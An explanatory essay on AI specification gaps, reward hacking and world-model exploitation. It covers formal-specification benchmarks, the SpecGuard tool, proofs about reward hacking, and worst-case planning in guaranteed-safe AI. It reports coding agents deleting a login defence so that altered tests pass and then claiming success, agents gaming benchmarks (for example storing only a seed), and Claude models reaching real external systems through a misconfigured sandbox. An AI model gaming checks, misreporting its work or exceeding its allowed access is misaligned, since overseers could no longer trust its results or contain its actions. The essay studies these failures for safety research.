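AI agents increasingly write both the code and the proof that it is correct, which makes the specification the weak point. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can write the specification too. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks taken from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agent reads a problem in ordinary English and writes two formal rules for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. One rule defines which inputs are valid, and the other which outputs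 are correct for a given input.

One of their examples asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first appears at position 1, counting from 0. If the output rule only requires the list to contain 20 at the reported position, it also accepts position 3, and a verifier could certify a program that gives this wrong answer. An input rule that requires each number to be larger than the one before would exclude this list, although the problem allows repeated numbers.

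Each rule can be too strict or too loose:

| | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Input rule | The proof doesn't cover some inputs that will occur | A correct program may be impossible to verify |
| Output rule | A correct program fails verification | A wrong program can pass verification |

The input rule is an assumption about what the program will encounter, so it serves as a world model. If it is too strict, the program may fail on inputs that its certificate doesn't cover. An output rule that is too loose is a specification gap. An input rule that is too loose or an output rule that is too strict wastes effort but doesn't let a wrong program through.

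The benchmark has separate tests for all four errors, about 234 per task on average. Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break one another's programs. The agents saw three sample tests, all cases that a good specification should accept. They had 75 minutes and $2.50 of computing per task. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed all tests of what it should accept |
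|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the two columns is widest for GPT-5.3-Codex. In nearly one task in five, its specification accepted everything it should but also accepted something it should have rejected. The three lowest-scoring models often failed because their specifications didn't compile. These results date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

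The errors don't come mainly from failing to understand the problem. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 tasks on which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and tested whether it could solve the same problems in ordinary Python. It solved 153 of them, or 82%. It also judged its own work unreliably, approving 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

The benchmark's contest problems are short and unusually precise. Requirements for real software are longer and vaguer, so they may well be harder for agents. A specification that passes every test may also still have a gap that no contestant thought of.

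*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour for agents based on language models. On one benchmark, models translated English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Such translations are usually grammatical, so a grammar checker will not catch these mistakes. The review gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The percentages are better evidence that the problem exists than of its current size.

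The same review describes a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of agents' unsafe actions. Even so, in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but we should expect this result when a rule forbids particular actions and allows similar ones.

### Tests that contradict the task

Coding agents usually work from a description in English and a set of tests, and they can treat the tests as the rule to satisfy. If a test is wrong, an agent that does what the description asks will fail it. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) describe a task that asked for a defence against attackers who hijack login sessions. Someone had altered a test to contradict this requirement. The agent deleted the line of code that provided the defence and reported that all the tests passed. Biyani and Dvijotham report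 that one recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheats on 81% of such tasks.

Their tool, SpecGuard, looks for the contradiction before any agent starts work. One AI agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether it is proved that no program f can satisfy both:

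¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

Researchers tested SpecGuard on tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, after altering the tests to contradict the task descriptions. The highest detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5, and the highest rate of formally proved conflicts was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. SpecGuard also flagged nine of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in recent GitHub projects, and proved eight of those nine.

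For comparison, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge directly whether each task was contradictory.

| Verdict on contradictory tasks | SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | about 57% | about 60% |
| No conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |

The judge wrongly cleared almost five times as many tasks as SpecGuard but caught slightly more conflicts. SpecGuard's advantages are that it usually reports when it can't reach a verdict and that anyone can check its proofs. It raised false alarms on 6.0% of unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge.

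A proof shows only that the two formal versions contradict each other, not that either one matches the original English or test. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 certificates by hand and found 52 faithful. The other eight could be valid proofs about a mistranslated task. The same model played all three roles in each run, so it could misread the description and the tests in the same way and miss a real conflict.

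SpecGuard also can't detect a rule that only leaves something out. If the tests don't cover the login defence, a program that includes it can satisfy both the description and the tests, so there is no contradiction to prove. Likewise, the delivery robot's limit on alarms doesn't contradict the wish to keep people away from toxic fumes, because the sealed container satisfies both, but the robot can still choose the storeroom.

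## A mathematical comparison of the two failures

In both failures, the planner ranks two plans in the wrong order. The delivery robot rated the corridor above the sealed container when its world model was wrong, and rated the storeroom above the container when its rule counted only alarms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a May 2026 paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, uses this similarity to compare the two failures mathematically. It proves that when there are enough policies to choose from, almost any error of either kind reverses the order of some pair of policies. It also shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation.

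### Ranking policies by value

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the system is in one of finitely many states and takes one of finitely many actions. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state, so it serves as the world model. A reward function R gives points for taking an action in a state, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

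The value J(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Lobel and Parr explain that discounting is equivalent to ending the rewards with probability 1 − γ after each step. The average number of steps is then 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 it is 10.

Another way to calculate the value is to count how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits in the same way. These visit counts, F, depend on the transition model and the policy but not on the reward. The value is then

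J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states s and actions a

Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if, for the same reward, there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Two reward functions, R and R′, are hackable if the same thing happens with them in place of T and T′, under a single transition model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) introduced this second definition, and the 2026 paper adapted it to transition models.

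The delivery robot can illustrate both definitions if we give it a single score to maximise. Suppose each plan loses half a point for every percentage point of risk, either of exposure or of an alarm.

| Plan | Exposure penalised, M1 | Exposure penalised, M2 | Alarms penalised, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 9.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Storeroom without a sensor | −6 | −6 | 9 |
| Sealed container | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

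When exposure is penalised, the corridor scores higher than the container under M1 but lower under M2, so the two transition models are exploitable. Under M2, the storeroom scores lower than the container when exposure is penalised but higher when alarms are penalised, so the two rewards are hackable.

The definitions don't cover a planner with a pass-or-fail limit, which can fail without any reversal. Under both M1 and M2, the container exposes the fewest people and the storeroom the most. The original planner still approved the corridor, because its risk under M1 was below the 1% limit. A guarantee that the two world models rank risks in the same order would not have prevented this approval.

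### Why large policy sets always contain a reversal

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room at 1 point, but the robot's reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. If each policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, there are eight policies, and the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. The robot's reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, but this does no harm because the owner values them equally. If the reward covered only the attic, it would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which are worth twice as much to the owner.

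Now suppose policies can involve chance. One policy cleans the attic 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise, and another always cleans the kitchen. On average, the first earns 0.9 points under both the owner's reward and the robot's, while the second earns 1 under the owner's and 0 under the robot's. The two-room reward, which was safe for eight fixed lists, is therefore hackable once the probabilities can vary.

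Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. If two rewards never reverse a pair of policies, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Suppose another policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy under one reward, but only as good as a 40% chance under the other. A coin that gives a 50% chance of the best policy is then worse than this policy under the first reward and better under the second, which is a reversal. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

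This argument also works for transition models. But many policies used in practice choose an action in each state without using the result of an earlier coin toss. For these, Skalse and colleagues relied on the fact that value is linear in the reward. Doubling all rewards doubles all values, and changing the sign of all rewards reverses every ranking. Transition models lack this linearity. Their probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and changing one of them can affect every later step.

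The 2026 paper therefore needed a new proof. Its main theorem covers any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two value functions always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value).

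One way to picture the proof is to treat each policy as a point on a map and its value as the height of the ground there. Two value functions then form two landscapes over the same map. The gradient at each point is the direction of steepest climb. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a step uphill in one landscape goes downhill in the other, and the policies at the two ends of the step are a reversed pair.

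The same is true if the gradients merely differ in direction. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities and the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so raising either probability raises both values. Raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 still raises one value by about 0.01 and lowers the other by about the same amount.

The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. Ruling this out takes most of the proof. Each value function is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its shape on the subset determines its shape everywhere. If the gradients point the same way on the subset, they therefore do so everywhere. The two functions then have the same contour lines, and higher contours of one are also higher contours of the other. This makes the value functions equivalent, which contradicts the assumption.

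"Inevitable" describes this result fairly but is easy to misread. Two value functions that aren't equivalent rank some policies differently by definition. By the theorem, these differences also can't all be ties. On a large policy set, a useful world model can't be simplified so that it makes some policies tie without reversing the order of any pair.

Reversals can occur even among policies that sensible training might produce. The theorem applies to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, because that set contains an open subset however small the margin. For the same reason, it applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies, which take one favoured action in each state with at least some chosen probability below 1.

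### From a possible reversal to actual harm

A reversed pair does harm only if training or planning moves from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that would be excellent in reality but score badly on the proxy, and training on the proxy is unlikely to find these. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change.

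Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising an imperfect proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small environments, each with a true reward and a series of proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, but it shows that hackable rewards often cause no such drop.

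Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that the definition is too strict to identify a reasonable proxy. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earned. Average speed, for example, is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Their definition also suggests a remedy, penalising a policy if its visit counts move too far from the base policy's. They proved that with a suitable penalty, any improvement in the penalised score guarantees some improvement in the true reward.

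### Rewriting exploitation as hacking

Suppose that policy π is better than π′ in the real world, but a faulty world model ranks π′ higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a recipe for a new reward function, R′, that produces the same mistake in the real world. It subtracts one set of real-world visit counts from the other:

R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

The following invented example has two combinations of state and action, and an effective horizon of 10.

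| State and action | Visits by π | Visits by π′ | New reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| B | 2 | 7 | +5 |

Under R′, π earns 8 × (−5) + 2 × 5 = −30, and π′ earns 3 × (−5) + 7 × 5 = 20. The difference of 50 is the sum of the squared differences in visit counts, 5² + 5², which is positive whenever the counts differ. They must differ because the original reward gives the two policies different values in the real world. The original reward and R′ therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, which makes the two reward functions hackable.

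The reverse fails in the paper's counterexample. One reward gives a point whenever the agent takes action 1, and another gives a point whenever it takes action 2. One policy always takes action 1, and the other always takes action 2. At γ = 0.9, the policies earn 10 and 0 under the first reward, and 0 and 10 under the second, so the rewards are hackable. But no transition model can reverse the ranking of the two policies while the reward stays the same, because the points depend only on the action and not on the next state.

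The counterexample doesn't extend to every set of policies. If one policy took action 1 only in the first of two states and another took it only in the second, their totals would depend on how long each spent in its own state, so a different transition model could reverse their ranking. But the counterexample does show that a faulty reward can favour an action regardless of its consequences, whereas a faulty transition model can only misrepresent what happens afterwards. When the reward is wrong in this way, checking the counterexample's two policies under every world model would give the same ranking each time.

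Model exploitation is not a kind of specification error, although the recipe for R′ might suggest that it is. R′ rewards whatever π′ does more often than π. For the humanoid robot that "lifted" a box by striking a pose, R′ would reward striking the pose with an empty hand, which nobody wanted or specified. R′ also matches the faulty world model on only one pair of policies and may rank others quite differently. Constructing R′ exactly also requires the real visit counts, so anyone who could do it would already know how the two policies behave in reality.

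The substitution test still separates the two failures because it replaces the world model and keeps the original specification. With real physics, the pose no longer scores well on the robot's original reward, whereas better physics would not lower the storeroom's score.

### Choosing from a short list

Engineers often have to choose among a few trained policies. A finite list doesn't contain every small variation on a policy, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Skalse and colleagues proved a more favorable result for rewards in this case: on a finite policy set, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

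The proof gradually changes a reward into its negative. Every ranking must reverse along the way, and just before the first reversal there is a tie. At that point, the new reward differs from the original but hasn't reversed the ranking of any pair.

The 2026 paper found that this proof needs the extra condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always do. A reward can then rank A above B, rank B above A, or tie them. Compared with a reward that ranks A above B, these are equivalent, hackable and trivial, respectively, so none of them is the partner that the proof promises. With three policies whose visit counts are not on a line, a reward can tie two and rank the third above or below them. The condition is easy to meet in practice, and the correction leaves the broader conclusions of the 2022 paper intact.

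There is no matching guarantee for transition models, even with this condition. The paper's counterexample has two states and a reward of 1 point for taking the right action in each. One policy always takes the right action, one always takes the wrong one, and one takes the same action in both states, so it is right in only one of them. At γ = 0.9, these policies earn 10, 0 and between 0.5 and 9.5 points respectively under any transition model. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so all the models are equivalent.

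This disproves the guarantee but is not an example of danger, because no error in the world model can lead to the wrong choice among these three policies. The paper does not determine which finite sets allow a non-equivalent, unexploitable pair.

Experiments in which world models rank a small number of policies are fairly encouraging. Ariq and Ahmad point out in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) that whether a model ranks two policies correctly depends on the difference between its errors on them. If it underestimates both by 12 points, their order stays the same. A Google DeepMind team reports in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) that a video world model ranked eight robot policies accurately, although it underestimated their success rates.

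In a less successful case, *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two learned world models with a conventional simulator on eight policies. One world model ranked all eight correctly. The other underestimated the three best policies, which had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. It predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, so it ranked the best policy last of the three. Someone who trusted this model would have picked the 82% policy instead of the 85% one, losing only three percentage points of success rate.

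Training policies further inside a world model is riskier than using the model to rank a fixed list of policies. Ariq and Ahmad ranked 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, running and walking, and their world models put roughly 2% and 10% of the pairs in the wrong order. They then trained ten policies per task further inside the frozen model, and the reversal rates were 30% and 20%. One policy's real score fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the model rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. But on average the scores in the model fell as well, so Ariq and Ahmad don't regard this as the usual kind of exploitation, in which training raises the predicted score while the real one falls.

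### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since small reversals may not matter, the 2026 paper also defines a version with a tolerance, ε. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the two policies differ by more than ε under both models. The paper calculates how long the effective horizon can be before two models can be ε-exploitable.

The answer depends on δ, the largest amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. (It is half of ε_T, the transition error in the simulation lemma described earlier.) For rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

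H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, no reversal can exceed the tolerance. With a per-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. With an error of 0.0001 and the same tolerance, H = (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101. So a model that is 100 times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long.

The formula follows from the tight form of the simulation lemma by Lobel and Parr. If the reward is correct and the effective horizon is h, the model's error on any policy is at most

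B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If the ranking of a pair of policies reverses by more than ε in both models, the errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. No such reversal is possible if B is at most ε. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 10 = 1, which equals the tolerance ε.

A two-state example shows why any longer horizon can be unsafe. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a pit, and nothing afterward. In one transition model, going left is safe and going right carries a 1% chance of a fall at each step. In the other model, the risks are swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe direction is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so the two models rank the directions in opposite orders, each by a margin of exactly 1 point. Any longer horizon would push that margin above the tolerance.

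A fixed tolerance of 1 point becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because it is 9% of the maximum value at a horizon of 11 but 1% at a horizon of 101. If we instead set the tolerance at a tenth of the maximum value, the same bound allows horizons of about 12 and 1,112. The square-root relationship is therefore partly a result of measuring the tolerance in points.

The bound describes the worst case, and most models do better. The paper compares it with actual reversals in a three-state example at γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10. The comparison covers policies that take the first of two actions with the same probability in every state.

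| Alternative to the first transition model | Per-step error δ | Actual largest reversal | Bound on the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model blended with 30% random movement | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Random model found by search | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Another random model found by search | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The last model has a smaller maximum error than the one above it but a far larger reversal. The reversal depends on whether the errors favour the wrong policy, which δ does not measure.

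For a robot that learns from video, the guarantee would probably be useless. A generated frame is almost never exactly right, so if every distinct frame counts as a state, δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + ε. A slightly wrong shade of grey on the table would count as much as a box that jumps into the robot's hand. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) makes a related criticism of such bounds, that a wrongly predicted state need not be catastrophic if its reward is still reasonable. Engineers also can't calculate δ without knowing the true transition model, so they would have to estimate δ from data.

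### When the world model and the reward are both wrong

The theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions, and a planner that always knows which state it is in. A robot with a camera doesn't meet these conditions, because positions vary continuously and one object can hide another. The 2026 paper leaves such cases to future work.

It also varies only one component at a time. Its definition of exploitation compares two transition models under the same reward, and its definition of hacking compares two rewards under the same transition model. The main theorem is broader, since it covers any two value functions. It therefore implies that reversals also exist when both components are wrong, but it doesn't attribute a reversal to either of them. (Robust decision processes, which plan for the worst transition model in a set, usually take the reward as given too.)

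The full bound by Lobel and Parr does cover both errors. In the notation used here, with a maximum reward error of ε_R, it is

h − (1 − ε_R) × h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, a reward error ε_R of 0.01 raises the largest possible error in a policy's value from 1 to 1.1. But a single room without a sensor could raise ε_R to 1. The largest possible error would then be 11, the entire range of possible values, even with a perfect world model.

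## Worst-case planning in guaranteed-safe AI

Because no engineer has a perfect world model, worst-case planning uses a set of models and rejects any plan that breaks the safety specification under even one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues include this method in guaranteed-safe AI, their proposal for giving powerful AI systems numerical safety guarantees. Worst-case planning works well against model exploitation but does nothing to close a specification gap, and in the chemical-delivery example it leads to more harm than trusting a single wrong model.

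### How the proposal works

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. They cite civil engineering as a better precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later used a deeper theory of structures to cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

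In their scheme, the AI system doesn't act on the world directly. It proposes an output, such as a plan or a program, and the output goes ahead only if a verifier approves it. They set three requirements:

- The specification expresses the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to the world model.
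- The world model covers every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allows for too many possibilities rather than too few.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of work in its list of priorities.

Teams can build each part with more or less rigour, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

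| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties |
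| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all audited by people |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

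The humanoid robot's video simulator would be at Level 1 for world models. The delivery robot's limit on alarms is at Level 3 for specifications, since an engineer wrote it by hand for one measurable property. Progress on either world models or specifications doesn't bring progress on the other. For example, if a team derived the alarm rate from the laws of physics, its specification would still only limit alarms.

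A third scale, for verifiers, runs from no guarantee (Level 0) through various kinds of testing to a proof short enough for a person to read (Level 10). Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above.

### Planning around unpredictable people

People are often the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing each person's possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification against every one.

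Suppose a robot must not drive into people, and in its world model a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot needs 1.5 seconds and 1 metre to stop, and the pedestrian could walk 3 metres towards it in that time. To be safe without predicting where the pedestrian will go, the robot must start braking while they are still more than 4 metres apart.

This handles uncertainty efficiently, but the specification still covers only collisions, so a robot that parks in front of the fire exit satisfies it whatever the pedestrian does.

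### Robust decision processes

The mathematics of worst-case planning is older than the proposal. Engineers usually estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process from past data, and small errors in these estimates can badly degrade the resulting policy. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces each estimate with a set. For a state s and an action a, the set P(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the planner treats as possible. The best worst-case value of a state is then

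V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of the average of [r(s, a, s′) + V′(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state, r is the reward for this step, and V′ is the worst-case value from the next step onward. The formula describes a game in which the planner picks an action and an opponent then picks the least favourable distribution. Working backwards from the last step gives a complete policy.

The formula depends on a condition that Iyengar calls "rectangularity", which means that the opponent's choice at one step never limits its later choices. This can make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose one of a building's two fans is broken, but nobody knows which. A delivery robot passes both, with a 10% chance of setting off an alarm at the broken fan and no chance at the working one. The total chance of an alarm is 10%, whichever fan is broken. A rectangular set lets the opponent break each fan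 as the robot reaches it, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Overestimating the risk is a safe error, but it could make the planner reject a good route.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that, with suitable sets of possible transition probabilities, worst-case planning takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning. In a path-planning example, it gave a much better worst-case travel time even with only a crude guess at the uncertainty.

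In both papers, the opponent controls what happens next but cannot change the reward r, which defines what counts as good. A safety specification can serve as r. For example, if the reward is −1 for a delivery that sets off the alarm and 0 otherwise, a plan's worst-case value is minus the highest alarm probability the opponent can cause. The plan meets the 1% limit if that value is at least −0.01.

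### What a model set can guarantee

Write S(π, m) for the probability of specified harm when the planner follows plan π in world model m, and L for the limit. Worst-case planning accepts π only if

S(π, m) ≤ L for every m in the model set.

Let w be the true world. If w is in the set, it is one of the models that the check covered, so

S(π, w) ≤ L.

The planner doesn't need to identify the true model, and the guarantee still ensures that no plan can pass the check because of a mistake about the world.

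What people care about is H(π, w), the probability of intended harm in the true world. Adding and subtracting S(π, w), as before, gives

H(π, w) = S(π, w) + [H(π, w) − S(π, w)] ≤ L + [H(π, w) − S(π, w)].

The bracket, which is the specification's share of the error, depends only on the plan, the true world and the specification. Adding models to the model set therefore doesn't change the bracket for any given plan. It can only change which plans remain available.

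The first part of the guarantee also weakens if the true world might lie outside the set. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. Engineers could make a similar allowance for the specification, but they would need to know how much harm the specification leaves out.

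Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make the same distinction for software that AI agents write. A "requirement gap" separates what people want from the written requirements, and a "model gap" separates the real world from the assumed one. They argue that a proof closes neither gap, and that narrowing one does not necessarily narrow the other. In one case, an optimiser had to balance work among the specialised parts, or "experts", of a neural network. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. No model gap is needed to explain this result, so planning for many possible traffic patterns would probably not have prevented it.

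Other failures involve both an error in the world model and a gap in the specification. In three of 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models working on hacking exercises reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and got into the real systems of three organisations. The evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated, which was an error in the world model. Krentsel and colleagues add that the requirements didn't oblige the models to stop when they found evidence against that assumption. Considering a set of world models that included one where the environment wasn't isolated would have addressed the first problem but not the gap in the requirements.

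### A proof for every possible world

At Level 5 of the world-model scale, the specification must hold in all possible worlds. The true world, w, is certainly one of them, so we no longer need to assume that w is in the set, but the bracketed term remains.

In the earlier example, a program should find a number's first position in a sorted list, but the faulty rule accepts any position where the number appears. A verifier can prove that the program obeys this rule for every possible sorted list. The program can still return a later position when the number is repeated, and that error comes from the rule, not from an unexpected input.

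For physical plans, Level 5 is almost impossible to reach, because in some conceivable world the sealed container cracks on every delivery. Even with ordinary model sets, as the set grows, the plans that remain acceptable are those whose specified harm depends least on what the world is like. Sealing the flask reduces this dependence by containing the fumes. Cutting the wire to the alarm reduces it further, because a disconnected alarm stays silent regardless of whether the ventilation works, the flask leaks or anyone is in the room.

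Both gaps can close if what people want is narrow enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255. If people want only the correct sum, starting again from 0 after 255, the specification can state that exactly and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so the bracket is zero. If they also want the circuit not to overheat, they have to extend both the specification and the model, and either could again miss something.

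### The delivery robot plans for the worst

The delivery robot can now consider both M1, in which the ventilation works, and M2, in which it fails. It compares each plan's highest alarm rate with the 1% limit.

| Plan | Value | Highest alarm rate | Meets the limit | Highest exposure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 20% | No | 20% |
| Storeroom without a sensor | 9 | 0% | Yes | 30% |
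| Sealed container | 6 | 0.8% | Yes | 0.8% |

The planner correctly rejects the corridor and chooses the storeroom, the more valuable of the two remaining plans. The next table compares the resulting exposure with the exposure from two other planners. One uses only M1, and the other plans for the worst case under a rule that limits exposure instead of alarms.

| True world | Trusts M1, limits alarms | Worst case, limits alarms | Worst case, limits exposure |
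|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (ventilation works) | 0.5% (corridor) | 30% (storeroom) | 0.4% (container) |
| M2 (ventilation fails) | 20% (corridor) | 30% (storeroom) | 0.8% (container) |

Under the alarm rule, the cautious planner does more harm in both worlds. Its caution raises exposure from 20% to 30% if the ventilation has failed, and from 0.5% to 30% if the ventilation works.

The result depends partly on the values in the example. If the container had a value of 9.5, the cautious planner would have chosen it, and caution would have reduced the harm. But the storeroom would still have passed the check.

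A worst-case check also changes the mix of plans that the planner can choose from. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate plans exploit a gap in the safety specification. If the check rejects none of those 10 but 60 of the other 90, the share of plans that exploit a gap rises from 10% to 25%. The share rises whenever the check rejects a smaller proportion of the plans that exploit a gap than of the plans that don't.

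### When caution blocks a gap

The opposite can also happen, because exploiting a gap often requires knowing reliably where it is. Suppose the planner's floor plan may be out of date, so it adds a third model, M3, in which the ventilation works but someone has fitted a gas sensor in the storeroom. Under M3, the storeroom plan sets off the alarm on 30% of deliveries, so the planner rejects it and takes the sealed container. Exposure stays below 1% even though M3 is false and nobody has improved the specification.

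In the example with 100 plans, suppose the check rejected 9 of the 10 plans that use a gap and 60 of the other 90. Only one of the remaining 31 plans, about 3%, would use a gap.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a real case in which this might have worked. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under labels and returns them on request. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program kept only a "seed", the starting number for the pattern, and regenerated the values when asked. It ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test. With varied, unpredictable data, it would probably have failed the same tests, even though nobody had written down the requirement that the store keep the data it is given. Krentsel and colleagues still recommend both improving the test data and adding the requirement, since better data alone would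 leave the requirement missing.

So worst-case planning may well prevent some specification exploitation, especially by a robot in an unfamiliar building. Plans that depend on fooling a person or on an unreliable software bug can easily fail, so a planner that checks them against a broad set of models will tend to reject them. A plan that uses a room with no sensor is more likely to pass, because its outcome is much easier to predict. The protection also weakens as the planner learns. Once the robot has inspected the storeroom and found no sensor, the planner removes M3 from the set and the storeroom plan passes again.

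Dalrymple and colleagues also require specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, which should help a little because the system then has no reason to keep optimising them. An alarm rate of 0% earns no more credit than 0.8%, which removes one reason to tamper with the alarm. In the delivery example, however, the system favours the storeroom for its speed and convenience, and the limit on alarms doesn't remove that incentive.

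### The critics and Ammann's replies

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy may track people's judgements of harm in normal situations but stop tracking them once a system optimises for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, particularly for a system that plans well. In the delivery example, alarms and exposure match perfectly for the corridor and the container, so an engineer who had studied only those two plans would have had good reason to trust the sensor.

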